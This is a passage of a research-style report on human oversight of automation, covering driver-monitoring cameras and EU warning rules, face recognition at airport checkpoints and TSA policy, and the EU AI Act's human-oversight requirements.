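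Reagan and colleagues compared automated and manual driving by having 29 participants each drive a Volvo S90 for four weeks. All three groups of participants did more distracting things with their hands and eyes, such as eating or using a phone, when Pilot Assist was on. Volvo changed the car's software during the study, and only the last group had warnings that escalated in colour and sound. Throughout the month, that group was distracted for more than 30% of its time with Pilot Assist.

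This does not show that the new warnings failed, because the last group also differed from the others in other ways. The researchers had recruited its members because they drove on highways a lot, and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the other groups' training emphasised the limits. A fair test would have randomly assigned similar drivers to the old or the new warnings.

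Both cars relied on torque sensors, so neither study shows how drivers adapt to cameras. They will probably adapt in some way. A driver who now nudges the wheel to stop an alert could learn to glance up from a phone often enough to avoid one.

### Footage that leaves the car

A camera that can detect a driver using a phone also records the driver's face, passengers and private moments. In April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the practice, and one recalled a video of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had assured customers in its privacy notice that camera recordings were anonymous and not linked to them or their vehicle. But seven of the former employees told Reuters that their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where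 the car's owner lived. Reuters could not establish how widespread the sharing was or whether it had stopped.

Those examples appear to come mainly from cameras that film the car's surroundings. Tesla's owner's manual states that cabin camera images stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing, and that the camera does not identify the driver. A passenger or someone who borrows the car may not know whether the owner has turned on data sharing.

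EU law takes much of that decision away from the owner and the manufacturer. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new vehicles to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The manufacturer must design the system so that it deletes data immediately after processing and never makes them available to third parties. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), add that the system may "only continuously record and retain data necessary for the system to function". It must work as a "closed-loop system", which suggests that in practice the data are processed inside the vehicle. The system may use a camera, provided it does not identify anyone.

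The requirement took effect on 7 July 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590*, 2023), at first only for new types of vehicle. Since 7 July 2026 it has covered all new vehicles. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a proposal based on the EU's rules. The proposal could spread this approach beyond Europe.

### What the EU's warnings can miss

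At 50 km/h or more, the EU's system must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds, for example at their lap or the gear lever. The limit is six seconds at lower speeds, and manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. A car at 130 km/h travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

A glance up can also restart the count. Manufacturers must ignore very brief glances but may set the threshold as low as 50 milliseconds. If half a second is enough to restart the count, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for three seconds and then at the road for half a second could spend 86% of the time looking at the phone and never receive a warning. The rules allow stricter warnings but do not require them.

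The official test is also easier than ordinary driving. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. A car could therefore pass even if its monitoring system works poorly with the sunglasses and hats that Krishnamoorthi asked about, although the rules require a failure warning if something blocks the sensor for more than a short time. Boeing's simulator test of the stabiliser fault similarly left out the other warnings that pilots would face.

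In cars with partial automation, the EU's warning is also allowed to turn itself off while another system steers and controls speed, if that system monitors the driver appropriately. The strictest privacy rule, which requires immediate deletion, covers the warning systems, so it may not apply while the driver is supervising automation. Data from the manufacturer's separate monitoring would seem to fall under general data-protection law, which is less specific about what a car may keep.

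### What investigators lose when cars delete the data

NHTSA's investigators relied on stored data, such as onboard video and vehicle logs, to assess 446 crashes in detail. For the other 510, they relied mainly on accounts from Tesla, the company they were investigating, and had video and logs for only some of the crashes.

However, much of the case against Autopilot did not depend on footage of the driver. An investigator can establish that a driver reacted late by using a forward-facing camera to see when the hazard became visible and a record of the controls to see when the driver braked or steered. Cabin footage can show why, which helps in choosing a remedy. A sleeping driver needs an earlier alarm, while one who looked at a lorry without noticing it may need a different display.

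Stored footage can protect drivers too, for example by showing that they were watching the road when the car did something unexpected. Manufacturers can use it to learn why their monitoring system failed to detect a phone or wrongly classified a resting hand as inattention. If every car deletes its data immediately, the manufacturer has to rely on test drivers, who may behave better than its customers.

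The EU also requires event data recorders, which, according to EUR-Lex, store critical information from shortly before, during and immediately after a collision. One compromise would be to add a few seconds of gaze directions and warning times to that record, but no images. An investigator could then learn, for example, that the driver had looked down for four seconds and ignored a warning, and employees would have no video to share. The EU would probably have to relax its immediate-deletion rule to allow this.

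Crash records would still leave out the times when drivers caught the automation's errors. To estimate how often drivers catch these errors, researchers also need data from ordinary journeys, which they can collect with drivers' consent, as IIHS and MIT did. Samples of 14 and 29 people are too small to measure rare failures, but a larger volunteer study would intrude on far fewer people than permanent recording in every car.

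### Cockpits and control rooms

Gaze indicates attention more reliably in a car than in a cockpit. A driver who looks at their lap for several seconds is almost certainly neglecting the road, but a pilot has to look at many places in turn, and the right one depends on the phase of flight. On Asiana 214, the runway lights drew the pilot's attention away from the airspeed, so a camera that checked only whether the pilot was facing forward would have given no warning.

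A useful system would need a standard for how often someone should check each reading, the same standard Moray and Inagaki demanded of complacency research. The system might alert the crew if neither pilot had looked at the airspeed for ten seconds during the final approach. In a control room, it could highlight aircraft under DIRC's control that the human had not looked at for two minutes. Staff could satisfy either system by looking at readings without taking them in, so an employer would still have to plant faults to check for this.

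Lockout would be dangerous in both settings. A car can slow down and return the steering to its driver, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A controller responsible for 50 aircraft would lose DIRC's help when they were least ready to work without it. Alerting a colleague would be safer, if one was present.

The EU's rule that data be deleted immediately would suit pilots who, like many of EASA's respondents, doubt that data about their bodies would stay private. The employer could still misuse any warning the system sent to a supervisor. The employer would also have to respect the AI Act's limits on emotion recognition at work. Unlike a driver in a private car, an employee may be unable to turn the system off.

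Cockpit voice recorders continually record over old conversations, and international rules restrict use of the remaining recordings largely to accident investigation. An airline could store gaze data in the same way, which would give investigators better evidence than the crew's memories. But until an accident happened, the airline could not use the data to learn which instruments its pilots were neglecting, unless pilots agreed to let someone analyse anonymous samples from ordinary flights.

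## Face recognition at airports

At an airport identity check, a camera films the passenger, and an officer oversees the algorithm that compares the passenger's face with a stored photograph. Driver-monitoring cameras, by contrast, film the person overseeing the automation.

### From a photograph to a decision

At an automated passport gate, the traveller places a passport on a scanner while a camera takes a live photo. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe the steps that follow. Software finds the face in each image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then calculates a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the two templates treated as vectors:

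similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A score of 1 means the two templates point in exactly the same direction. If the score exceeds a threshold set in advance, the gate opens. Otherwise, an officer compares the traveller with the passport.

The threshold balances two kinds of error. In a false match, the system treats two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it rejects the passport's rightful owner. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

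Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people use an airport's gates each day and five of them carry someone else's passport. At a false non-match rate of 1%, the gates would reject about 500 genuine travellers a day. Impostors tend to choose a passport whose photo resembles them, so suppose that the gates accept one of the five and reject four. Officers would then see about 504 rejected travellers, only four of them impostors. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) warns that staff may get into the habit of explaining away rejections and overruling them. If officers wrongly clear one of the four impostors, they let in as many as the gates do. More careful officers would not catch the impostor whom the gates accepted, because that person never meets an officer.

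These gates use one-to-one matching, which compares a face with one document. In one-to-many matching, the system compares a face with every template in a gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate for one comparison is *p* and the gallery holds *N* other people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the comparisons are independent, searching a gallery of 5,000 people with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 39% chance of producing at least one false match. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 0.5%. Searching a gallery therefore requires a much stricter threshold than comparing a face with a single photo. For some uses of biometric identification, the EU's AI Act also requires two people to confirm a match.

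### False matches that look right

A stricter threshold leaves the human reviewer with errors that are harder to catch, because the only strangers who still pass are those whose photos the algorithm scores as very similar. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 801 untrained volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs of high-quality photos, nine of which were false matches by one of four commercial algorithms. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's decision.

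Human reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings, where the false match rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They missed 21% at the strictest settings, where the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Miss rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so an airport that relies on human review has a reason to test its staff with an algorithm before buying it.

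The stricter setting is still safer. It produces about one-hundredth as many false matches, so although reviewers miss about two and a half times as large a share of them, only about one-fortieth as many get past both the software and the reviewers. But human review contributes less when the threshold is strict, and searching a gallery requires a strict threshold.

The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine pairs. That figure is probably too high for an airport, because the researchers chose genuine pairs with low scores and showed three times as many false matches as genuine ones. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about having staff recheck everyone. In the hypothetical airport above, if staff wrongly overrode the system for just 1% of accepted travellers, they would stop almost 500 more genuine passengers a day.

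### Seeing the algorithm's decision first

Reviewers often know what the algorithm has decided when they compare the faces. To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. They excluded 33 people who got an easy pair of celebrity faces wrong. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from either a computer or a human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information.

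The researchers separated two effects that a simple error rate mixes together. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much resemblance a person requires before answering "same". If *H* is the share of matching pairs that people call "same" and *F* is the share of non-matching pairs that they call "same", then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

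*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means people are guessing. A lower *c* means they are more inclined to answer "same".

| Label | Matching pairs called "same" (*H*) | Non-matching pairs called "same" (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
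| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity. A wrong "same person" label lowered the catch rate from 81% to 75%. The volunteers apparently still examined the faces but accepted a weaker resemblance, whereas in the cockpit experiments attention lapsed. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a small loss of sensitivity.

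Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on their seven-point scale of certainty. This is true near the middle of the scale, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step. It made no difference whether the label came from a person or a computer, although 18% of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone and only 8% distrusted a computer's. The effect could be larger at an airport, because an officer whose system is nearly always right has a better reason to follow it than these volunteers had. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when face masks made the comparison harder.

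### When the algorithm is usually right

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues used a real algorithm and made non-matching faces rare, as they are at a border. Their 110 participants, all living in London, judged 160 pairs of faces, 10% of which did not match. They judged each pair without help and then again with the algorithm's help. Of the participants, 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score and the other 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The algorithm was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

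Help from the algorithm raised sensitivity by about the same amount in both groups. This means only that people combined their own judgement with good advice, not that they became better at seeing differences between faces. No participant reached 100%, although they could have done so by copying the algorithm. Those who saw only the decision were also more inclined to answer "match", which is the more dangerous tendency when the task is to find impostors. Trust in AI, measured with ten questions, did not predict how far a person followed the algorithm.

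Mueller, Hancock and colleagues recommend showing officers the score instead of just a decision. But their algorithm never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch one. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), with 75 people and an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. Adding the score to the decision improved overall accuracy by about one percentage point, but it helped only when the algorithm was right. A reviewer who sees "match, 70% similar" for two strangers may take the number as further evidence that they are the same person.

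In an earlier experiment with 94 people, Kokje and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. What participants were told made no significant difference to their performance. A reviewer who knows the overall accuracy rate still does not know which answers are wrong, so disclosing it is a weak form of transparency for this task.

Officers also have to work quickly. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the decision of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own.

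Participants switched to the system's correct answer 1,513 times and abandoned a correct answer for its wrong one 138 times. They switched more often when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, but their acceptance of the system's errors did not rise significantly. With only two system errors at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed such a rise. The faces also disappeared before participants saw the system's decision, whereas an officer can look again. An earlier version with an easier test showed no statistically significant effects.

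These participants were not border officers, but experience alone may not help much. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues cite research in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than untrained people, although specialist facial examiners do reliably better. Selecting officers who are good at matching faces may therefore be more useful than a general instruction to be careful. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 30 to 40 of the 94 participants were more accurate than the algorithm in each condition where they had its help, although the group on average was not.

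An airport could also hide the algorithm's decision from officers at the desk, who currently know that the gate has rejected every traveller sent to them. If the gates also sent a few accepted travellers there at random, officers would have to compare the faces without knowing the result. Some genuine passengers would wait longer, but the airport would get an independent check on false matches, which otherwise pass through the gates unnoticed.

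### Two programmes at American checkpoints

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face recognition in two ways, which news reports sometimes confuse. At an ordinary checkpoint, a camera compares the traveller's face with the photo on their identity document, unless the traveller refuses. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (Van der Velde, 2026) reports that these cameras are at hundreds of airports.

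The other programme, PreCheck Touchless ID, compares a live photo with a gallery of passport, visa and similar photos that the government already holds. It expanded rapidly in early 2026, according to The Points Guy's *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID is now live at more than 60 airports*. Passengers have to opt in through an airline. The far more common one-to-one check applies unless travellers opt out, which they can do only if they know they are allowed to.

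TSA promotes Touchless ID mainly for its speed. A spokesperson told The Spokesman-Review, in *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports*, that "the officer just waves them right into the checkpoint". Passengers save time by not handing over a document. The lanes are also faster because the programme is new and few people have joined, an advantage that will shrink as more do. The quotation suggests that the officer does little checking of their own, although false matches are hardest to spot in a gallery search.

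The security case is stronger for one-to-one matching. People make errors in roughly 20% to 30% of standard laboratory comparisons of unfamiliar faces, according to Hua and colleagues, and good algorithms do far better. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (January 2025) reported favourable results from tests by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department.

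### The oversight board's report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, released *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* on 9 May 2025, after studying TSA's programme for years. It is a staff report because the board could not vote. President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January, leaving one active member, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

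The report supports some of TSA's claims. The Washington Times (2025) describes it as relatively favourable, since it found that the technology can match faces to documents better than human screeners. But a high average can hide differences between groups. Whitford and Hughes (2025), in *US PCLOB staff urge accuracy standards for TSA facial recognition vendors*, report that the staff wanted DHS to set accuracy standards to avoid such differences. The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026) adds that TSA's own testing found a gap in match rates for Black travellers.

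Even a small gap in error rates between groups matters at this scale. If the system wrongly rejected 1% of one group and 2% of another (again, invented rates), both would have a match rate of at least 98%, but members of the second would face extra checks twice as often. Officers who saw these rejections might also start to associate that group with fraud.

The PCLOB staff recommended that participation remain voluntary and that TSA explain the programme better. According to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC, the staff also found that the DHS privacy chief had not carried out a compliance review required by a departmental directive. It was unclear whether the directive was still in force, and the staff asked DHS to clarify this.

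Rules on keeping photographs vary by agency and passenger. TSA says it normally deletes Touchless ID data in less than 24 hours and does not give the images to law enforcement or immigration authorities for surveillance, according to SlashGear's *TSA Is Expanding PreCheck System*. Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* reports that the agency claims to delete photos taken at ordinary checkpoints immediately, but admits it may keep some for longer to test the system. US Customs and Border Protection, which handles international travel, deletes citizens' photos after 12 hours but can keep non-citizens' photos for up to 75 years, according to The BL:UF.

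TSA's exception for testing creates the same conflict as driver monitoring. To find out whether the system works worse for some groups, researchers need photos linked to correct identities. Volunteers could provide these photos, and TSA could delete everyone else's immediately.

### Opting out in practice

TSA's signs explain that the scan is optional, but Engadget notes that the lettering can be small and the signs badly placed or missing. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, collected travellers' experiences for *Comply to Fly?*. Engadget reports that 99% had not been told they could refuse, and that 67% reported negative treatment for opting out, including verbal abuse and extra scrutiny.

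The League recruited people through a campaign that told them about their right to refuse and asked them to report what happened, so neither percentage represents all passengers. Travellers who had a bad experience had more reason to reply, which probably inflated the 67%. The 99% is less affected, because whether an officer mentioned the choice depends little on the traveller's attitude. Van der Velde points out that some coverage wrongly attributed the corresponding 1% figure to DHS.

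Even people who know the rules can have difficulty opting out. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion* reports that Senator Jeff Merkley, a leading critic of the programme, had trouble doing so. Refusing means contradicting an officer while other passengers wait. A system could avoid this by offering the choice on the screen before turning on the camera.

### Legislation and expansion since the report

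The day before the report appeared, Merkley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require TSA to notify passengers before each use of face recognition and get their express consent, according to The Lobby News' *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025). It is milder than a 2023 version, which would have banned the technology unless Congress specifically authorised it.

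In the ACLU's *Vote Yes* (2025), civil-liberties groups told the Senate's commerce committee that a bill to limit TSA's use of facial recognition would be a significant step forward. Airlines, airports and travel businesses opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. In *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025), the privacy group Papers, Please! also objects to the bill, but because it would authorise TSA to verify passengers' identities and photograph those without an approved document.

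The committee was due to consider the bill on 30 July 2025 but postponed it. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up* reported that Republican sources alleged TSA had worked behind the scenes to stop the bill, but the sources were anonymous, so this is weak evidence. LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill in committee in September 2026. *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported that TSA was introducing new biometric gates that month.

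Much of this dispute would remain even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate. According to The Record, Merkley's office claims that TSA plans to use face recognition at 430 airports and eventually make it compulsory. TSA describes the scan as voluntary, but as long as the right to refuse depends on TSA's own policy, the agency can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Critics also fear that cameras installed to check documents will later be used for other purposes. Better accuracy would not address this fear, because it would make those other uses more effective.

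### The European opinion on storage

In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted its *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition*. The French authority had asked whether airports and airlines could use the technology to speed up passengers' journeys. The opinion covers security checkpoints, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges (Riehle, *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports*, 2024). The board compared four ways of storing passengers' facial templates.

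| Where the template is stored | Who controls access | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | Passenger | Can comply, with safeguards |
| In a central database, encrypted | Passenger, who alone holds the key | Can comply, with safeguards |
| On a central airport server | Airport | Does not comply |
| In the cloud, encrypted | Airline or its cloud provider | Does not comply |

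The second and fourth arrangements both store encrypted templates centrally, but they differ in who holds the key. If only the passenger can unlock a template, the airport cannot search for that person later without their involvement, and a thief who copied the database could not read it. If the airline holds the key, passengers have to trust its staff, contractors and future plans. The harms that concerned the board included tracking by the operator and access by outsiders (Balajawahar, 2024).

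By this reasoning, voluntary enrolment is not enough. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB opinion on facial recognition in airports* explains that EU law requires data protection by design, and that the board rejected the last two arrangements partly because less intrusive ones were available. Touchless ID resembles the rejected airport server in that the authorities control the gallery. EU law does not govern TSA's checkpoints, but the comparison shows that an opt-in programme with quick deletion can still fail to meet EU requirements.

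Passenger control has drawbacks. Taking out a phone uses up some of the time that face recognition was meant to save, and a passenger with a flat battery needs a staffed desk. An airport without access to the templates also cannot investigate a pattern of errors afterwards. These drawbacks seem acceptable at a lounge or baggage desk, where the main benefit of face recognition is convenience. The opinion's conclusions do not automatically extend to border control, which has a different purpose.

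### Whether privacy measures win passengers over

Clear notice, a real choice and prompt deletion might make passengers trust face recognition more, but the evidence from airports does not show this. The League's survey measured how TSA treated people, not whether better treatment would have increased their trust. The number of people who join Touchless ID does not show it either, because using face recognition is a poor measure of trust in it.

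TSA could test the effects separately. On randomly chosen days, officers at some checkpoints could tell every passenger that they can refuse face recognition, while other checkpoints relied on the usual signs. Researchers could then compare how many people refused and how much passengers trusted the agency afterwards. They could vary what passengers are told about deletion in the same way.

The two results might move in opposite directions. More passengers might refuse the scan because they had learned that they could, while those who accepted it might trust TSA more. An agency that judged the trial only by the number of faces scanned would consider this outcome a failure.

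## European law on human oversight, explanation and aviation AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as picking a face out of a crowd or managing workers. The European Commission expects 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, separately limits fully automated decisions about people. EASA is translating the AI Act's requirements into separate rules for aviation.

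### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that a person must be able to override the system as well as being present. The provider must enable overseers to do the five things in the table, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples come from earlier cases, most of which the Act does not cover.

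| What the overseer must be able to do | Example of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Asiana 214's crew did not know when the autothrottle stopped protecting their speed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Pilots shut down an engine on the strength of one false message |
| Interpret the output correctly | Clinicians saw heat maps of a biased model's reasoning and still followed its advice |
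| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Polish employment advisors had this power, but some managers discouraged them from using it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A controller who switched off DIRC in heavy traffic would have to handle every aircraft alone |

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides Article 14 into 12 requirements and finds that eight address risks specific to AI, including automation bias. None of them sets a measurable standard, such as a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a manual, a stop button and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether overseers catch the system's errors.

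Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. One example is using cameras to search an airport terminal for a particular person. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate, so some of the most serious uses at airports may be exempt.

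The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two work "separately". In Edakoth and colleagues' face-matching experiment, reviewers missed 21% of the false matches from the strictest settings. If two reviewers missed them independently, both would miss about 4%. But a stranger who looks enough like the wanted person to fool one reviewer will often fool another, so the real figure would be higher. It would probably be higher still if one reviewer could see the other's answer.

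### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Article 26's requirement for authority and support could have helped the Polish advisors, and the logs could show how often overseers override the system. The article does not specify how many cases one overseer may handle per hour.

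Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU has amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason was that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. IntuitionLabs lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

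| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on most emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk purposes in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop it. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be trained, but an employer whose system is not high-risk has to prove less.

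### Emotion recognition at work

The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban matters for monitoring pilots and controllers because a camera or heart-rate sensor that detects tiredness might also pick up signs of anger or frustration.

The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, list one example of what the ban does not cover as detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An airline that complied with data-protection law could therefore use the kind of sensors in EASA's survey to warn a tired pilot, but it could not use the same signals to rank pilots by how cheerful they seemed.

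Stress detection is harder to classify. A system that detects a pilot's acute stress during an emergency to offer help has a plausible safety purpose. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices interpret the safety exception narrowly and exclude general monitoring of stress levels at work from it. An airline using stress signals in flight would therefore need to keep them from managers who assess pilots' general wellbeing or performance.

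### Whether the law can make overseers aware of their bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier say they believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. The clause on automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history barely explains why it is the only bias mentioned. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on over-reliance and called for safe design and appropriate training to overcome it, but the final recitals omit that passage.

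Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias only on the provider, although the deployer controls many of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer influences how tired, busy and well trained the overseers are and decides how to hold them accountable. For example, a provider may display a clear warning about over-reliance, but if an air traffic service assigns one controller to a sector that needs two, that controller may be fully aware of automation bias and still have no time to check the advice.

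Article 26 fills part of this gap by requiring competent and well-supported overseers, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat a notice about the bias as enough to create awareness. In the simulator experiments, even the most effective awareness training reduced only commission errors, which gives some reason for concern. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that authorities should instead read Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

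Such measures can also go too far. A provider worried about liability might fill the screen with warnings about the system's reliability, leading overseers to reject more of its correct outputs. In the earlier example of a machine that errs in 2% of cases, each additional percentage point on the false override rate adds 98 errors per 10,000 cases. If all errors did equal harm, the catch rate would have to rise by 49 points to compensate. The deployer and the people affected by its decisions would bear the harm from the added errors, not the provider.

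Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers may have accepted this drawback to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is coherent where the main concern is autonomy, but it is a poor one in a cockpit, where passengers care more about surviving than about having a human decide.

### The difficulty of enforcement

To punish a failure to enable awareness, an authority would have to show that something was wrong with the oversight. One bad decision is weak evidence of that, because an overseer who accepts a wrong output from a system that is right 99% of the time may have trusted it appropriately and been unlucky. Laux and Ruschemeier add that for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

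This objection is stronger in some fields than in others. Nobody can know for certain which job seeker deserved the most help, but researchers can show a radiologist an old scan whose diagnosis later tests confirmed, or give a controller advice that would lead to a loss of separation. In medicine and aviation, an authority could require the provider to plant errors and report what share of them the human overseers catch. The Act does not require such a test, and in these sectors that is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of proof.

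Civil claims may offer another route. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that in February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to problems of proof with AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, allows courts to presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. That would help someone injured by a badly designed system more than someone injured because an employer understaffed a control room.

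Laux and Ruschemeier want the solution to come through harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into detailed technical specifications. A provider that follows a published harmonised standard can presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers, so the standards greatly influence what "remain aware" will mean in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias and human–AI interaction, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the results.

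If a standard only referred to current research, providers would not know which design to choose, because the findings vary with the task. For example, showing the system's confidence score helped people use a perfect face-matching algorithm but did not help them catch the errors of an imperfect one. A standard could instead prescribe a test. It might require testing the intended kind of overseers at a realistic pace, with a known number of wrong outputs, and measuring their catch rate and false override rate. The provider could then use whatever warning, display or training produced a good result.

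### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials have discretion to override the algorithm or that their involvement be meaningful. Green argues, based on the evidence, that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect.

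His larger complaint is that such policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer critics by promising that an official will check every output. The promise makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, even if nobody has tested whether officials can catch its errors. When harm follows, the agency can blame the official. This extends Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because the official's presence also helps to justify the system before it fails.

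Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then present evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency goes ahead. He calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS shows why the evidence matters, because it relied on pilot responses that Boeing had tested only under easier conditions.

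Aviation already has much of the institutional oversight that Green wants, through certification, incident reporting and independent investigation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how this might work for AI in air traffic control. Safety and audit staff separate from the controllers could demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system. Unlike a controller at the radar display, they would have time to examine many cases. But they could not stop a collision two minutes away, so they can only complement the controller.

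### The case for keeping a human check

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give three reasons for human oversight: people may correct errors and bias, someone can be held accountable, and people can show empathy by considering an individual's circumstances. They acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on AI or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but still find a human check preferable from a regulator's point of view.

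In one of their examples, automated systems analyse airline booking data to identify passengers who may be criminals, and police officers review the results before deciding whether to investigate someone. In a 2022 ruling on this data, the EU Court of Justice noted that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. Without the officers' review, those passengers could have faced consequences only because of an unusual booking. The figure is a good reason to check the systems' alerts, though it does not show how many dangerous passengers the systems or the officers missed.

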